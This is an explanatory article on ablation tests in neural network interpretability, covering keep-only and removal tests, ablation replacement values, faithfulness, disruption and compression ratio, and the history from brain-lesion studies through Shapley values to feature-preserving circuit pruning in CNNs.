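# Ablation tests of whether a learned feature depends on a small circuit: circuit size, compression ratio and disruption

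## What the test measures

In an ablation test, a researcher switches off some parts of a neural network and measures what happens to something it computes. The word comes from biology and surgery, where it means the removal of tissue. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, is usually credited with bringing it to computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. He had in mind systems whose parts engineers had built for a purpose. In a neural network, training adjusts the weights, often millions or billions of them, until the outputs come out right, and nobody decides which weights do which job. Researchers have to work that out afterwards, and ablation is one of their main tools. They commonly use it to test whether a quantity inside the network depends on a few components or on many.

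### Units, features and circuits

A network passes an input, such as an image or text, through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these numbers are the network's activations. A *unit* is whatever component the researcher switches on or off. It may be a single neuron, a convolution kernel (a small grid of weights that a vision network slides across an image) or an attention head (a part of a language model that carries information from one word position to another). It may also be a sparse direction that an auxiliary network extracts from a layer, or a single connection between two components.

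A *feature* is a quantity the network computes that tracks some property of its input, for instance how strongly a patch of an image resembles a circle. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, give the general form:

$$f(x) = F_l(x) \cdot \hat{f}$$

Here $F_l(x)$ is the list of activations that the first $l$ layers produce for the input $x$, and $\hat{f}$ is a direction in the space of such lists. The feature is the projection of $F_l(x)$ onto $\hat{f}$. The experiments use the simplest case, the activation of one filter in a vision network. Researchers run the same tests on *behaviours*, which appear in the network's output. A standard example is the small language model GPT-2 completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

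A *circuit* is a subset of units and connections that a researcher claims computes the feature or behaviour, and the *complement* is the rest of the network. Nothing in the network marks the boundary between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. It acknowledges that the circuit one finds depends on how one defines the graph, picks the connections and scores the result.

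### Keeping the circuit and removing it

In the *keep-only test*, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. If the feature survives, the circuit is sufficient. In the *removal test*, the researcher ablates only the circuit. If the feature collapses, the circuit is necessary, meaning that the rest of the network cannot produce the feature without it.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. Either of two lamps can light a room, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. A torch that runs on two batteries in series needs both, so each battery is necessary but not sufficient.

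The same thing happens in real networks. ESM2-8M, a protein language model with eight million weights, nearly always predicts the amino acid methionine when the first position of a protein is hidden. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, ran both tests on it with zeros as the replacement value. Switching off one attention head in the last layer, L6H8, broke the prediction in about 65% of their test sequences, while switching off any other head in that layer had a negligible effect. Yet L6H8 on its own restored the prediction in only 5% of sequences, so a researcher who ran only the removal test might wrongly report it as the whole circuit. A head in the first layer, L1H8, restored the prediction in 50% of sequences on its own, and the two together restored it in 100%. L1H8 helps build the signal that determines which positions L6H8 attends to, so L6H8 receives little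 of that signal when L1H8 is off.

Those figures come from ablation at the hidden position alone. When Jedryszek and Crook ablated at every position in the sequence, the most common minimal set changed to the attention module of layer 6 together with blocks of neurons in layers 1, 2 and 4. When only the hidden position was ablated, those blocks still processed the other positions, so the circuit could use their output without counting them as part of it.

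Much of the literature describes these experiments in terms of noising and denoising. *Noising* means running the network on a clean input and overwriting some activations with values from a corrupted input. *Denoising* means copying clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda, like Makou and colleagues, tie noising to necessity and denoising to sufficiency. But denoising a set of units is an easier test to pass than keeping only that set, because denoising can succeed with just a cross-section of the circuit, while the keep-only test needs the whole path. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a neuron one layer later combines the two words. Copying the neuron's clean activation into a corrupted run restores the answer without restoring the head, because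 that activation already includes the information the head copied. In a keep-only test with the head ablated, the neuron has to compute its value from the inputs that still reach it, and it fails.

### What goes in a unit's place

Switching a unit off is less simple than it sounds. The layers downstream still need a number from it, so the researcher has to supply one, and that number should carry no information about the current input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the usual choices. With $A(x)$ for the unit's activation on input $x$, they are:

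- **Zero ablation** replaces $A(x)$ with $0$.
- **Mean ablation** replaces $A(x)$ with $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$, the unit's average activation over a reference set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** replaces $A(x)$ with $A(X')$, the value the unit takes on some other input $X'$ drawn at random. Where the researcher instead pairs each input with a chosen counterpart, one that differs from it in the relevant respect, the usual name is *interchange* ablation.

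Li and Janson add a fourth, optimal ablation, which uses a constant fitted to do the least damage.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Later components may rely on a unit's average output as a constant offset, which zeroing the unit also removes. This is why Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) replaced activations with means in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of the Mary-and-John behaviour in GPT-2 small. Replacing an activation with its mean removes what varies across the reference inputs and preserves what is constant, which can include information the test should remove. In the original sentences a name always occurs twice, so averages over those sentences would still reflect the repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated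 names.

Resampling gives a unit only values it can actually take. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument for it, that zeros and means both push the network too far from activations it could produce by itself. However, a resampled value also carries information about the input it came from. *FlyHack* (2026), a stress test of claims about a model of the fly's visual system, shows how much the choice of replacement value can affect the result. With zeros, a greedy search found no adequate set of 60 connections or fewer in any of ten models. With means, it usually succeeded, with a median of 4.5 connections, largely because the means leaked information about the stimulus.

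### Four quantities

Let $m$ be the metric, the number a researcher reads off and averages over the test inputs. For a feature it can be the activation itself. For a language model it is often the difference between the scores (logits) of the right word and a wrong one. Write $m(M)$ for its value in the full model, $m(C)$ for its value when only the circuit runs, $m(M \setminus C)$ for its value when everything except the circuit runs, and $m(\varnothing)$ for its value when the researcher has ablated every unit. *Faithfulness* is then the score of the keep-only test:

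$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used this ratio, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, adopted it from that paper. The ratio subtracts the fully ablated network's score because that network still outputs something. Suppose the metric is 10 in the full model, 7 with the circuit alone and 4 with everything ablated. The raw figure of 70% overstates the circuit's contribution, since 4 of the 7 points are there without it. The circuit recovers 3 of the 6 points lost when everything is ablated, a faithfulness of 0.5.

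*Disruption* is the score of the removal test, on the same scale:

$$\text{disruption}(C) = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A disruption of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much harm as removing everything, and 0 means that removing it does no harm. Disruption equals 1 minus the faithfulness of the circuit's complement.

Either number can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that some ways of running the test on the GPT-2 circuit put its faithfulness above 100% or below 0%. A score above 1 usually means that the complement contained something that worked against the circuit. In the protein model, the isolated circuit predicted methionine at the first position more strongly than the full model does, but it also predicted methionine in 41% of cases at other positions, against 0% for the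 full model. The researchers had ablated the competing circuits that normally outweigh this one. Mueller and colleagues deal with this by using two scores, one that rewards high performance and one that penalises any departure from the full model in either direction.

The third quantity is the *minimal circuit size*. The researcher first fixes a *tolerance* $\tau$, the loss of faithfulness that still counts as acceptable, and then looks for the smallest circuit that stays within it:

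$$k = \min \{\, |C| : \text{faithfulness}(C) \geq 1 - \tau \,\}$$

If overshooting counts as failure too, the condition becomes $|1 - \text{faithfulness}(C)| \leq \tau$. In practice $k$ is the size of the smallest circuit anyone has *found*. A network with 100 units has $2^{100}$ subsets, far too many to try, and Heimersheim and Nanda remark that researchers typically test whether a set is sufficient and make no claim that it is the smallest. (The word "minimal" also has several stricter formal senses.)

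A circuit's size is hard to interpret without the tolerance used in the test. In GPT-2 small, the average score difference between the two names is 3.56, and the circuit of Wang and colleagues, running alone, falls short of the full model by 0.46. It keeps 87% of the full model's score, calculated without the empty-circuit baseline, so it passes at a tolerance of 15% and fails at 10%. Marks and colleagues examined a circuit of 86 nodes for one kind of subject-verb agreement, kept small so that people could label every node. Its faithfulness was 0.21, so although 86 nodes may be a sensible size for reading a circuit, it is far from the minimal size at any ordinary tolerance. Mueller and colleagues avoid picking a threshold by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and scoring the area under the resulting curve.

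The *compression ratio* is $N/k$, the number of candidate units divided by the number in the circuit. In the vision network AlexNet, one filter in the third convolutional layer has 12,864 kernels upstream of it. Hamblin and colleagues found a circuit of 13 of these kernels whose output correlates highly with the filter's original activations, a compression ratio of about 990.

The numerator of the compression ratio, the number of candidate components, needs as much scrutiny as the denominator, the size of the circuit. Hamblin and colleagues count only kernels with a causal connection to the filter. Counting every kernel in the network would have raised the ratio without changing the circuit. The GPT-2 circuit has two very different ratios, both correct, depending on how heads are counted. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which gives a ratio of about 5.5. Wang and colleagues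 count a head separately at each word position, and by that count the circuit contains 1.1% of the candidates, which gives a ratio of about 91.

### Other names for the same things

The terms "compression ratio" and "disruption" have no fixed definitions in this literature, so a reader comparing papers has to check how each one defines them. Mueller and colleagues call circuit metrics in general "largely not standardized".

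Most papers report circuit size as the fraction of units kept, which is the inverse of the compression ratio. Hamblin and colleagues call this fraction "sparsity", so a circuit with a sparsity of 0.1 contains 10% of the relevant kernels, and a lower sparsity means a smaller circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also measure sparsity by the fraction of connections kept, but the sparsity requirement in their search procedure sets a minimum for the fraction removed.

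Other papers use different names for what the removal test measures. Li and Janson use "ablation loss gap" for the rise in the model's loss after an ablation, which they do not rescale to a 0-to-1 range. Marks and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the change in the metric when they ablate a single node. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026), which studies circuits that score training examples, uses "gap reduction" for the share of the original separation between high-scoring and low-scoring examples that is lost when the circuit is removed. Gap reduction is close to disruption as defined above.

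"Completeness" is the most misleading of these terms because papers define it differently. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it and the full model respond alike when any set of the circuit's parts is removed from both. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines completeness as the faithfulness of the circuit's complement, which equals 1 minus disruption, so a perfect circuit scores 0. Chen and colleagues measure it as the distance between the model's output with the circuit and its output without it, so a good circuit has a large value.

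*Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity* (2026), a study of lab-grown neural tissue, uses "disruption" in a different sense. It deletes 10% of the recorded units and measures disruption as the distance between topological diagrams of the activity before and after the deletion. This measure has no fully ablated baseline and is not capped at 1.

### A worked example

The four cases below use a hypothetical network with 100 units, $u_1$ to $u_{100}$, each with an activation of 1. The researcher uses zero ablation and a tolerance of 10%, and the metric is the feature's value. In each case, the feature equals 1 in the full network and 0 when all units are set to zero. Faithfulness is therefore the value that remains in the keep-only test, and disruption is the value lost in the removal test.

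When the feature equals $u_1$, keeping only that unit leaves the feature at 1, so the minimal circuit size is 1 and the compression ratio is 100. Removing the unit drops the feature to 0, so the disruption is 1.

**The feature is the larger of $u_1$ and $u_2$.** Either unit alone gives 1, so the minimal size is again 1 and the ratio again 100. If the search happens to keep $u_1$, removing it gives a disruption of 0 because $u_2$ still supplies a 1. Disruption reaches 1 only when the researcher removes both units. Wang and colleagues use this structure, two identical circuits in parallel, as their running example of an explanation that is faithful but leaves out half the mechanism.

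The feature is the product of $u_1$ and $u_2$. Keeping only one unit gives $1 \times 0 = 0$, so the circuit needs both. Its size is 2 and its compression ratio is 50. Removing either unit gives a disruption of 1.

When the feature is the mean of all 100 units, keeping $k$ of them gives $k/100$, which must be at least 0.9 to meet the tolerance. The minimal circuit size is therefore 90 and the compression ratio is about 1.1, so there is no small circuit. Removing one unit gives a disruption of 0.01.

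| Feature | Minimal circuit size | Compression ratio | Disruption, one circuit unit removed | Disruption, whole circuit removed | Fewest units whose removal costs at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| larger of $u_1$, $u_2$ | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $u_1 \times u_2$ | 2 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mean of all 100 | 90 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 90 |

At a compression ratio of 100, removing one unit completely disrupts a feature that copies that unit but does not disrupt a feature that is the maximum of two units. The effect of removal therefore cannot be predicted from the ratio alone. Low disruption is also ambiguous. Removing one unit gives a disruption of 0 for the maximum, which a single unit can carry, and 0.01 for the mean, which no small set can carry. In a real network, measurement noise would make 0 and 0.01 look alike. The keep-only test distinguishes the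 two features, because keeping only one unit yields 1 for the maximum and 0.01 for the mean.

The organoid study argues that a structure supported by many interchangeable units should degrade gradually as units are removed, while one that depends on a specific set should break sharply when that set is removed. It is reasonable to infer a specific set from a sharp break if the deletion is compared with others of the same size. But a feature that survives the loss of one unit may have a hundred supports or only two, so its survival doesn't show that many interchangeable units support it.

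The last column of the table gives the smallest number of units whose removal destroys the feature. This number differs from the minimal circuit size for the maximum and the product, in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues prove the general version for circuits that they break down into OR gates (like the maximum), AND gates (like the product) and ADDER gates (like the mean). The smallest set of connections with the best possible faithfulness contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal does the most harm also contains every input to the ADDER gates, but it contains every input to the OR gates and only one input to each AND gate. A search that rewards only faithfulness and small size will therefore always drop the spare inputs to an OR gate, and the circuit it returns will score badly when it is removed.

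The results in the table also depend on the ablation and the metric. Under mean ablation, both formulas are undefined for this example, because every unit is always at 1. Replacing a unit with its average therefore changes nothing, and the denominators are zero. The metric matters most for the last feature. Hamblin and colleagues score a circuit by the correlation between its output and the original feature over 2,000 images, which is unaffected by changes of scale. If the 100 units rise and fall together across inputs, keeping a single unit under zero ablation yields one hundredth of the original mean on every input. The correlation is then 1, so the feature's minimal circuit size drops from 90 to 1.

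## Silencing single units, up to 2019

### From brains to artificial networks

The removal test is much older than neural networks. In the late eighteenth century, the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall proposed that different mental faculties are located in different regions of the brain. Pierre Flourens, a French physician, then looked for such regions by cutting parts out of animals' brains. According to a historical review, *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, animals lost balance and coordination without the cerebellum, and movement and judgment without the cerebrum. His instruments were too crude for small lesions, and he found no small region whose loss removed one specific mental function, so he concluded that these functions are spread over the whole cerebrum.

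Gall doubted that ablation experiments could settle anything, and asked how anyone could remove one part of a brain without affecting its neighbours. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, he also denied that the loss of a function after an ablation shows that the ablated part alone was responsible for it. The same doubts arose about the best-known case of localisation, Paul Broca's patient "Tan". In the 1860s, Broca traced Tan's loss of speech to a lesion in the left frontal lobe. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* notes that Tan's left hemisphere had extensive damage, and that Pierre Marie later called Broca's description speculative.

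In the twentieth century the psychologist Karl Lashley argued that intact brain tissue can take over from damaged tissue, and that the loss of a complex function depends on how much of the brain is destroyed rather than which part. In the hypothetical network of 100 units, the feature that copies $u_1$ corresponds to strict localisation, and the feature that takes the mean of all 100 units corresponds to Lashley's view.

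In an artificial network, a researcher can silence exactly one unit, measure the result and switch the unit back on, which avoids Gall's practical difficulty. In the late 1980s Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, with no rescaling of the difference to a 0-to-1 range. They wanted to understand the network and to shrink it by removing the least relevant units.

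### Do selective units matter more?

Neuroscientists and AI researchers had paid special attention to units that respond to one kind of thing, such as one class of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks depend on such units. They used three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map, the grid of outputs from a single filter.

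In their first experiment, Morcos and colleagues set units to zero in random order and plotted accuracy against the share of units removed. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and the same correct labels, the five that generalised best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. They concluded that networks that generalise poorly rely more on "single directions", meaning individual units or combinations of them.

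A curve averaged over random orders can't show that a function is concentrated in a few units, which is what that phrase suggests. In the 100-unit network, a feature that copies $u_1$ survives $k$ random removals with probability $1 - k/100$, which is also its average over many orders. The mean of all 100 units equals $1 - k/100$ in every order, so the two average curves are the same straight line, although one feature depends on a single unit and the other on all of them. The product of two units falls faster than this line, and the maximum of two falls more slowly. A steep curve is therefore better evidence that a network needs many units jointly and has few spares. This fits Morcos and colleagues' own explanation, that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something in use.

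Their second experiment addressed selectivity directly. They gave each unit an index

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to one class only scores 1. They then ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's index with the damage to the network's overall loss. In the digit network the rank correlation was 0.095, close to none. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of that effect came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network selective units mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm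 performance, and that trying to understand a network by studying such units could mislead.

### Average accuracy and accuracy on one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit experiment but measured accuracy on each class as well as overall. In an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit in the fifth convolutional layer that responds to beds. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, which on its own would have suggested that the unit was unimportant.

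Overall accuracy averages 365 equally weighted classes, so a 23-point loss on youth hostels lowers it by only 0.06 points. Even if the network went from recognising every youth hostel to recognising none, overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.3 points.

Many other units behaved like the bed unit. Silencing any single unit in the three plotted convolutional layers lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. But for more than half the units in the fifth layer, silencing the unit alone lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. More selective units did less damage to overall accuracy when silenced, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to accuracy on the worst-hit class.

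The second metric can be large by chance. With 365 classes and 200 test images in each, any change to the network will cause some class to lose several correct classifications, so the largest loss can be high even for a unit with no special role. Zhou and colleagues ran a control that answers much of this objection. They rotated the layer's activations onto a random set of axes, zeroed one axis and rotated back, which removes a random direction instead of a unit. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a real unit did. The damage from removing units was also predictable. A simple classifier trained on units from three networks predicted which of the 365 classes would be damaged most by removing each unit in two other networks, and it was right about 38% of the time, far more often than chance.

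Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, at each step adding to the group the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets had a negligible effect. This comes close to a test for a small circuit, but they never ran the ten units without the rest of the layer, so the result leaves open whether ten units are enough to recognise the class.

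How much a single unit matters also depends on training. Dropout silences a random share of units at each training step, which makes the network less dependent on any particular one. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the fifth layer, silencing a single unit there did much less damage to the worst-affected class, but silencing one in the fourth layer did more. In Morcos and colleagues' digit networks, dropout protected accuracy until the share of units silenced in the test roughly matched the share silenced in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than the others.

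### What one removal at a time misses

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed single units from a digit classifier that had only 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and scored 94.6% before any were removed. Removing unit 12 from the first layer lowered its score by 44.5 percentage points, with most of the loss on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, almost entirely on the digit 1, and removing unit 6 lowered it by only 1.4. Some removals also improved performance on particular digits. Removing unit 3 lowered the overall score by 25.4 points but raised the score on the digit 5 by 5.7.

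They then removed units in pairs and compared the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone. Removing some pairs did more damage than the sum. In one case, the network still recognised more than half of the sixes after losing either unit but misread them after losing both. Each unit had compensated for the loss of the other, which single removals would never reveal. In the 100-unit network, removing both $u_1$ and $u_2$ does more damage than the sum when the feature is their maximum, and less when it is their product. The comparison therefore distinguishes units that can substitute for each other from units that are both needed.

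Testing every part does not solve the problem if the parts are still tested one at a time. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled each transistor in turn on a simulated chip whose design is fully known, and checked whether the chip could still start several video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of another 1,560 made every game fail, and disabling any one of a further group stopped just one game. A researcher might call a transistor in this last group a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and are not specific to any game. The experiment correctly identified what each game needed, but naming a part after the behaviour that fails without it would be an error.

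In what neuroscientists call the Sprague effect, damage to one brain region disrupts a behaviour and further damage elsewhere partly restores it. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found something similar in a small network that plays Space Invaders. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had almost no effect on the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. They traced the network's most critical contributions to connections through which two neurons inhibit themselves and each other. A plausible explanation is that without its self-connection, neuron 0 stays active and disturbs the rest of the network, which it can't do once removed.

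Meyes and colleagues tested whether a much larger network, VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, could recover from damage. They removed a quarter of the filters in one of its two most sensitive layers, froze the earlier layers and resumed training. After one pass through the training images, top-five accuracy (how often the correct class was among the network's five top guesses) was within one point of the original. They repeated the cycle until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and the retrained network was still within four points. The remaining filters could learn to do the job, but the original network relied on the missing ones, since accuracy had dropped sharply before retraining. A removal test without retraining therefore measures what the trained network uses, which may be much more than the task requires.

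*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a later paper in the dispute over selective units, points out that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to *learn* selective units. Testing that requires discouraging selectivity during training and measuring how the network performs. The paper also describes a case in which single ablations made selectivity look unhelpful, while cumulative ablations of the same kind of unit made it look beneficial. It gives redundancy as a likely reason.

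### Averaging over many lesions

The obvious remedy is to remove units in every possible combination, but the results then need some kind of summary. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, borrowed one from game theory. The Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners according to what each adds to every possible group of the others. Keinan and colleagues treated the elements of a network as the partners and its performance as the proceeds. For a network with a set $N$ of $n$ units, the value of unit $i$ is

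$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the units in $S$ run. The binomial coefficient counts the groups of each size, so that every size has equal weight in the average. When $S$ is empty, the term compares the unit alone with the fully ablated network, which is a keep-only test. When $S$ contains every other unit, the term is an ordinary removal test. The Shapley value averages these two with everything in between.

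The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a network's performance among its units that meets four conditions. A unit that never changes performance gets zero, two interchangeable units get the same value, a unit's value for the sum of two metrics is the sum of its values for each, and the values of all units add up to the network's performance above the fully ablated baseline. A unit that lowers performance on average gets a negative value.

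Computing the Shapley value exactly is impractical because it requires testing every subset of units. Twenty units have about a million subsets, and the number doubles with each unit added. Researchers instead estimate the value by sampling. They add the units to an empty network one by one in random order, record how much performance changes when they add unit $i$, and average over many orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders on their game-playing network. Neuron 0 had looked irrelevant when they removed it alone, but by this estimate it was the most important neuron.

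*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) made the method workable for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters. Ghorbani and Zou ablated each filter by replacing its output with its mean, and they added two shortcuts. The first skips networks with so few filters left that they no longer work, because adding one more filter would change nothing. The second stops sampling filters that are already clearly inside or outside the top group and continues only with the borderline ones. Each shortcut reduced the computation roughly tenfold.

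Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. The top 20 therefore have a disruption of about 0.9, although they make up just over 0.1% of the filters. Ghorbani and Zou also scored filters by their value for one class and set aside those important to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 of the rest badly damaged recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. For the four classes they plotted, this ranking found critical filters more effectively than ranking filters by the damage caused by removing each one on its own.

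These numbers show that a few filters are necessary, but they give little evidence about whether those filters are sufficient. Many of the 100 highest-ranked filters are in the early layers and respond to simple properties such as colour and stripes, which most later filters presumably depend on. Removing them may resemble disabling one of the 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped every game.

Shapley values also can't show whether two units can substitute for each other or are both needed. In the 100-unit network, $u_1$ and $u_2$ each have a Shapley value of 0.5 whether the feature is their maximum or their product. For the maximum, the first unit added contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. For the product, this is reversed, so each unit's average contribution is the same. However, the smallest sufficient circuit has one unit for the maximum and two for the product. A researcher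 has to test particular sets of units to find the circuit's size, and has to know how those units are connected to explain the circuit.

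## From single units to circuits, 2020 to 2022

By 2019, researchers could rank a network's units by the damage their removal caused, but a ranking does not show which units work together or how. In March 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues claimed in *Zoom In*, an essay on image classifiers, that features are the basic parts of a neural network, that they correspond to directions in the space of neuron activations, and that weights connect them into circuits. Researchers who accept this look for the small set of connections that computes a given feature, instead of asking whether a given unit matters.

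One of their examples is a filter that responds to cars in the classifier InceptionV1. Their diagram of it shows three kernels, which combine features for windows, wheels and car bodies from the layer below. The diagram leaves out every other connection into the car filter and doesn't show how much of the filter's response would survive without them. It also goes back only one layer, so it doesn't explain the wheel and window features themselves. In 2022 Hamblin and colleagues took such diagrams as their template and published a method to fill these gaps. It selects the connections automatically, traces them back to the pixels and measures how well the feature survives.

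### Pruning a network down to one feature

They stated the task as an optimisation problem. Let $\theta$ be the network's list of weights, $\bar\theta$ the same list with some weights set to zero, and $f(\theta; x_i)$ the feature's activation on image $x_i$. The aim is to find

$$\min_{\bar\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i) \right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\bar\theta\|_0 \le \kappa, \quad \bar\theta_j \in \{\theta_j, 0\}$$

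The sum is the total change in the feature's activation over $n$ images. The first condition allows the circuit at most $\kappa$ nonzero weights, counted by $\|\bar\theta\|_0$. Under the second condition, each weight either keeps its trained value or becomes zero, which rules out retraining. Meyes and colleagues had found that networks can recover from heavy damage when training resumes, so a retrained circuit might be one that the original network never contained.

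Here the researcher fixes the circuit size instead of the tolerance and looks for the circuit that best preserves the feature. Repeating this for a range of sizes and picking the smallest acceptable one would give the minimal circuit size.

Hamblin and colleagues pruned whole kernels, which form the connections in their circuit diagrams. Even so, there are about $4 \times 10^{43}$ ways to choose 13 kernels from 12,864. They therefore gave each kernel a score of its own, called its saliency, and kept the $\kappa$ kernels with the highest scores. The scores came from research on making networks smaller, where they estimate how much the network's training loss would change without a given part. Hamblin and colleagues put the feature in place of the loss. The score they used most, ActGrad, is

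$$S = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{w=1}^{W} \left| a_{h,w} \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a_{h,w}} \right|$$

A kernel produces a grid of $H \times W$ activations, and $a_{h,w}$ is the activation at one position. Multiplying this activation by the derivative of the feature with respect to it gives a first-order estimate of how much the feature would change if the activation fell to zero. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every kernel, so scoring thousands of kernels takes little more computation than scoring one. Adding up a kernel's scores over many images gives its overall importance for the feature.

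A related score, SNIP, multiplies weights rather than activations by their derivatives. Both scores estimate the effect of removing one kernel from an otherwise intact network, but that effect can be very different in a circuit where nearly all the other kernels are gone. For example, if the output is the maximum of $u_1$ and $u_2$, losing one unit matters only once the other is gone. FORCE tries to account for this by pruning in ten rounds and recalculating the scores after each.

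To compare the methods, Hamblin and colleagues took 60 filters from each of several classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18. They kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels upstream of each filter and ran the resulting circuits on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class. All three gradient-based methods did better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights. The three performed about equally well, so recalculating the scores brought no clear gain. Hamblin and colleagues suggest this may be because each round of FORCE approximates the result of an earlier approximation, and errors may build up.

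They scored each circuit by the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between its activations and the filter's original activations. This score is more lenient than the optimisation problem, which penalises any change in the activation, because correlation ignores scale and the absolute value ignores sign. A circuit that exactly reversed the filter's response would still score 1.

Hamblin and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that anyone can recover the original activations from highly correlated ones. Multiplying by one constant and adding another is indeed enough. A high correlation is good evidence that the circuit responds to the same property of the image as the filter. It does not show that the circuit could replace the filter in the network, because the next layer would receive activations of the wrong size.

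### Thirteen kernels out of 12,864

Their worked example is conv3:56, the AlexNet filter for which they kept only 13 of 12,864 upstream kernels. The whole circuit is small enough to fit in one diagram. Its strongest connections apparently detect a magenta dot right of centre in the part of the image that the filter covers. A synthetic image generated to excite the original filter had suggested a much more complicated feature.

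Thirteen is almost exactly 0.1% of 12,864, and 0.1% was the smallest budget tested. Thirteen probably reflects that budget rather than a search for the smallest circuit that works, so the true minimum could be lower.

Few filters can be pruned this heavily. Hamblin and colleagues extracted circuits for all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, both in the ordinary network and in a version trained further with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero. In the penalised version, every filter kept a correlation above 0.99 when half its kernels remained. When 20% or less remained, some filters degraded quickly, while others survived even at 0.1%.

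The result at 50% is weaker than it looks, because the penalty had already done much of the pruning. In the last three layers of the penalised network, only 54% to 63% of kernels had weights of appreciable size, so a method that keeps half of them discards few that were active. The results at 0.1% show how unusual conv3:56 is, since about 81% of the penalised network's circuits at that budget were *disconnected*, meaning that no chain of kernels linked the image to the filter. Hamblin and colleagues gave these circuits a correlation of 0. The method may have caused some of these failures, because it scores kernels individually and doesn't require the ones it keeps to connect.

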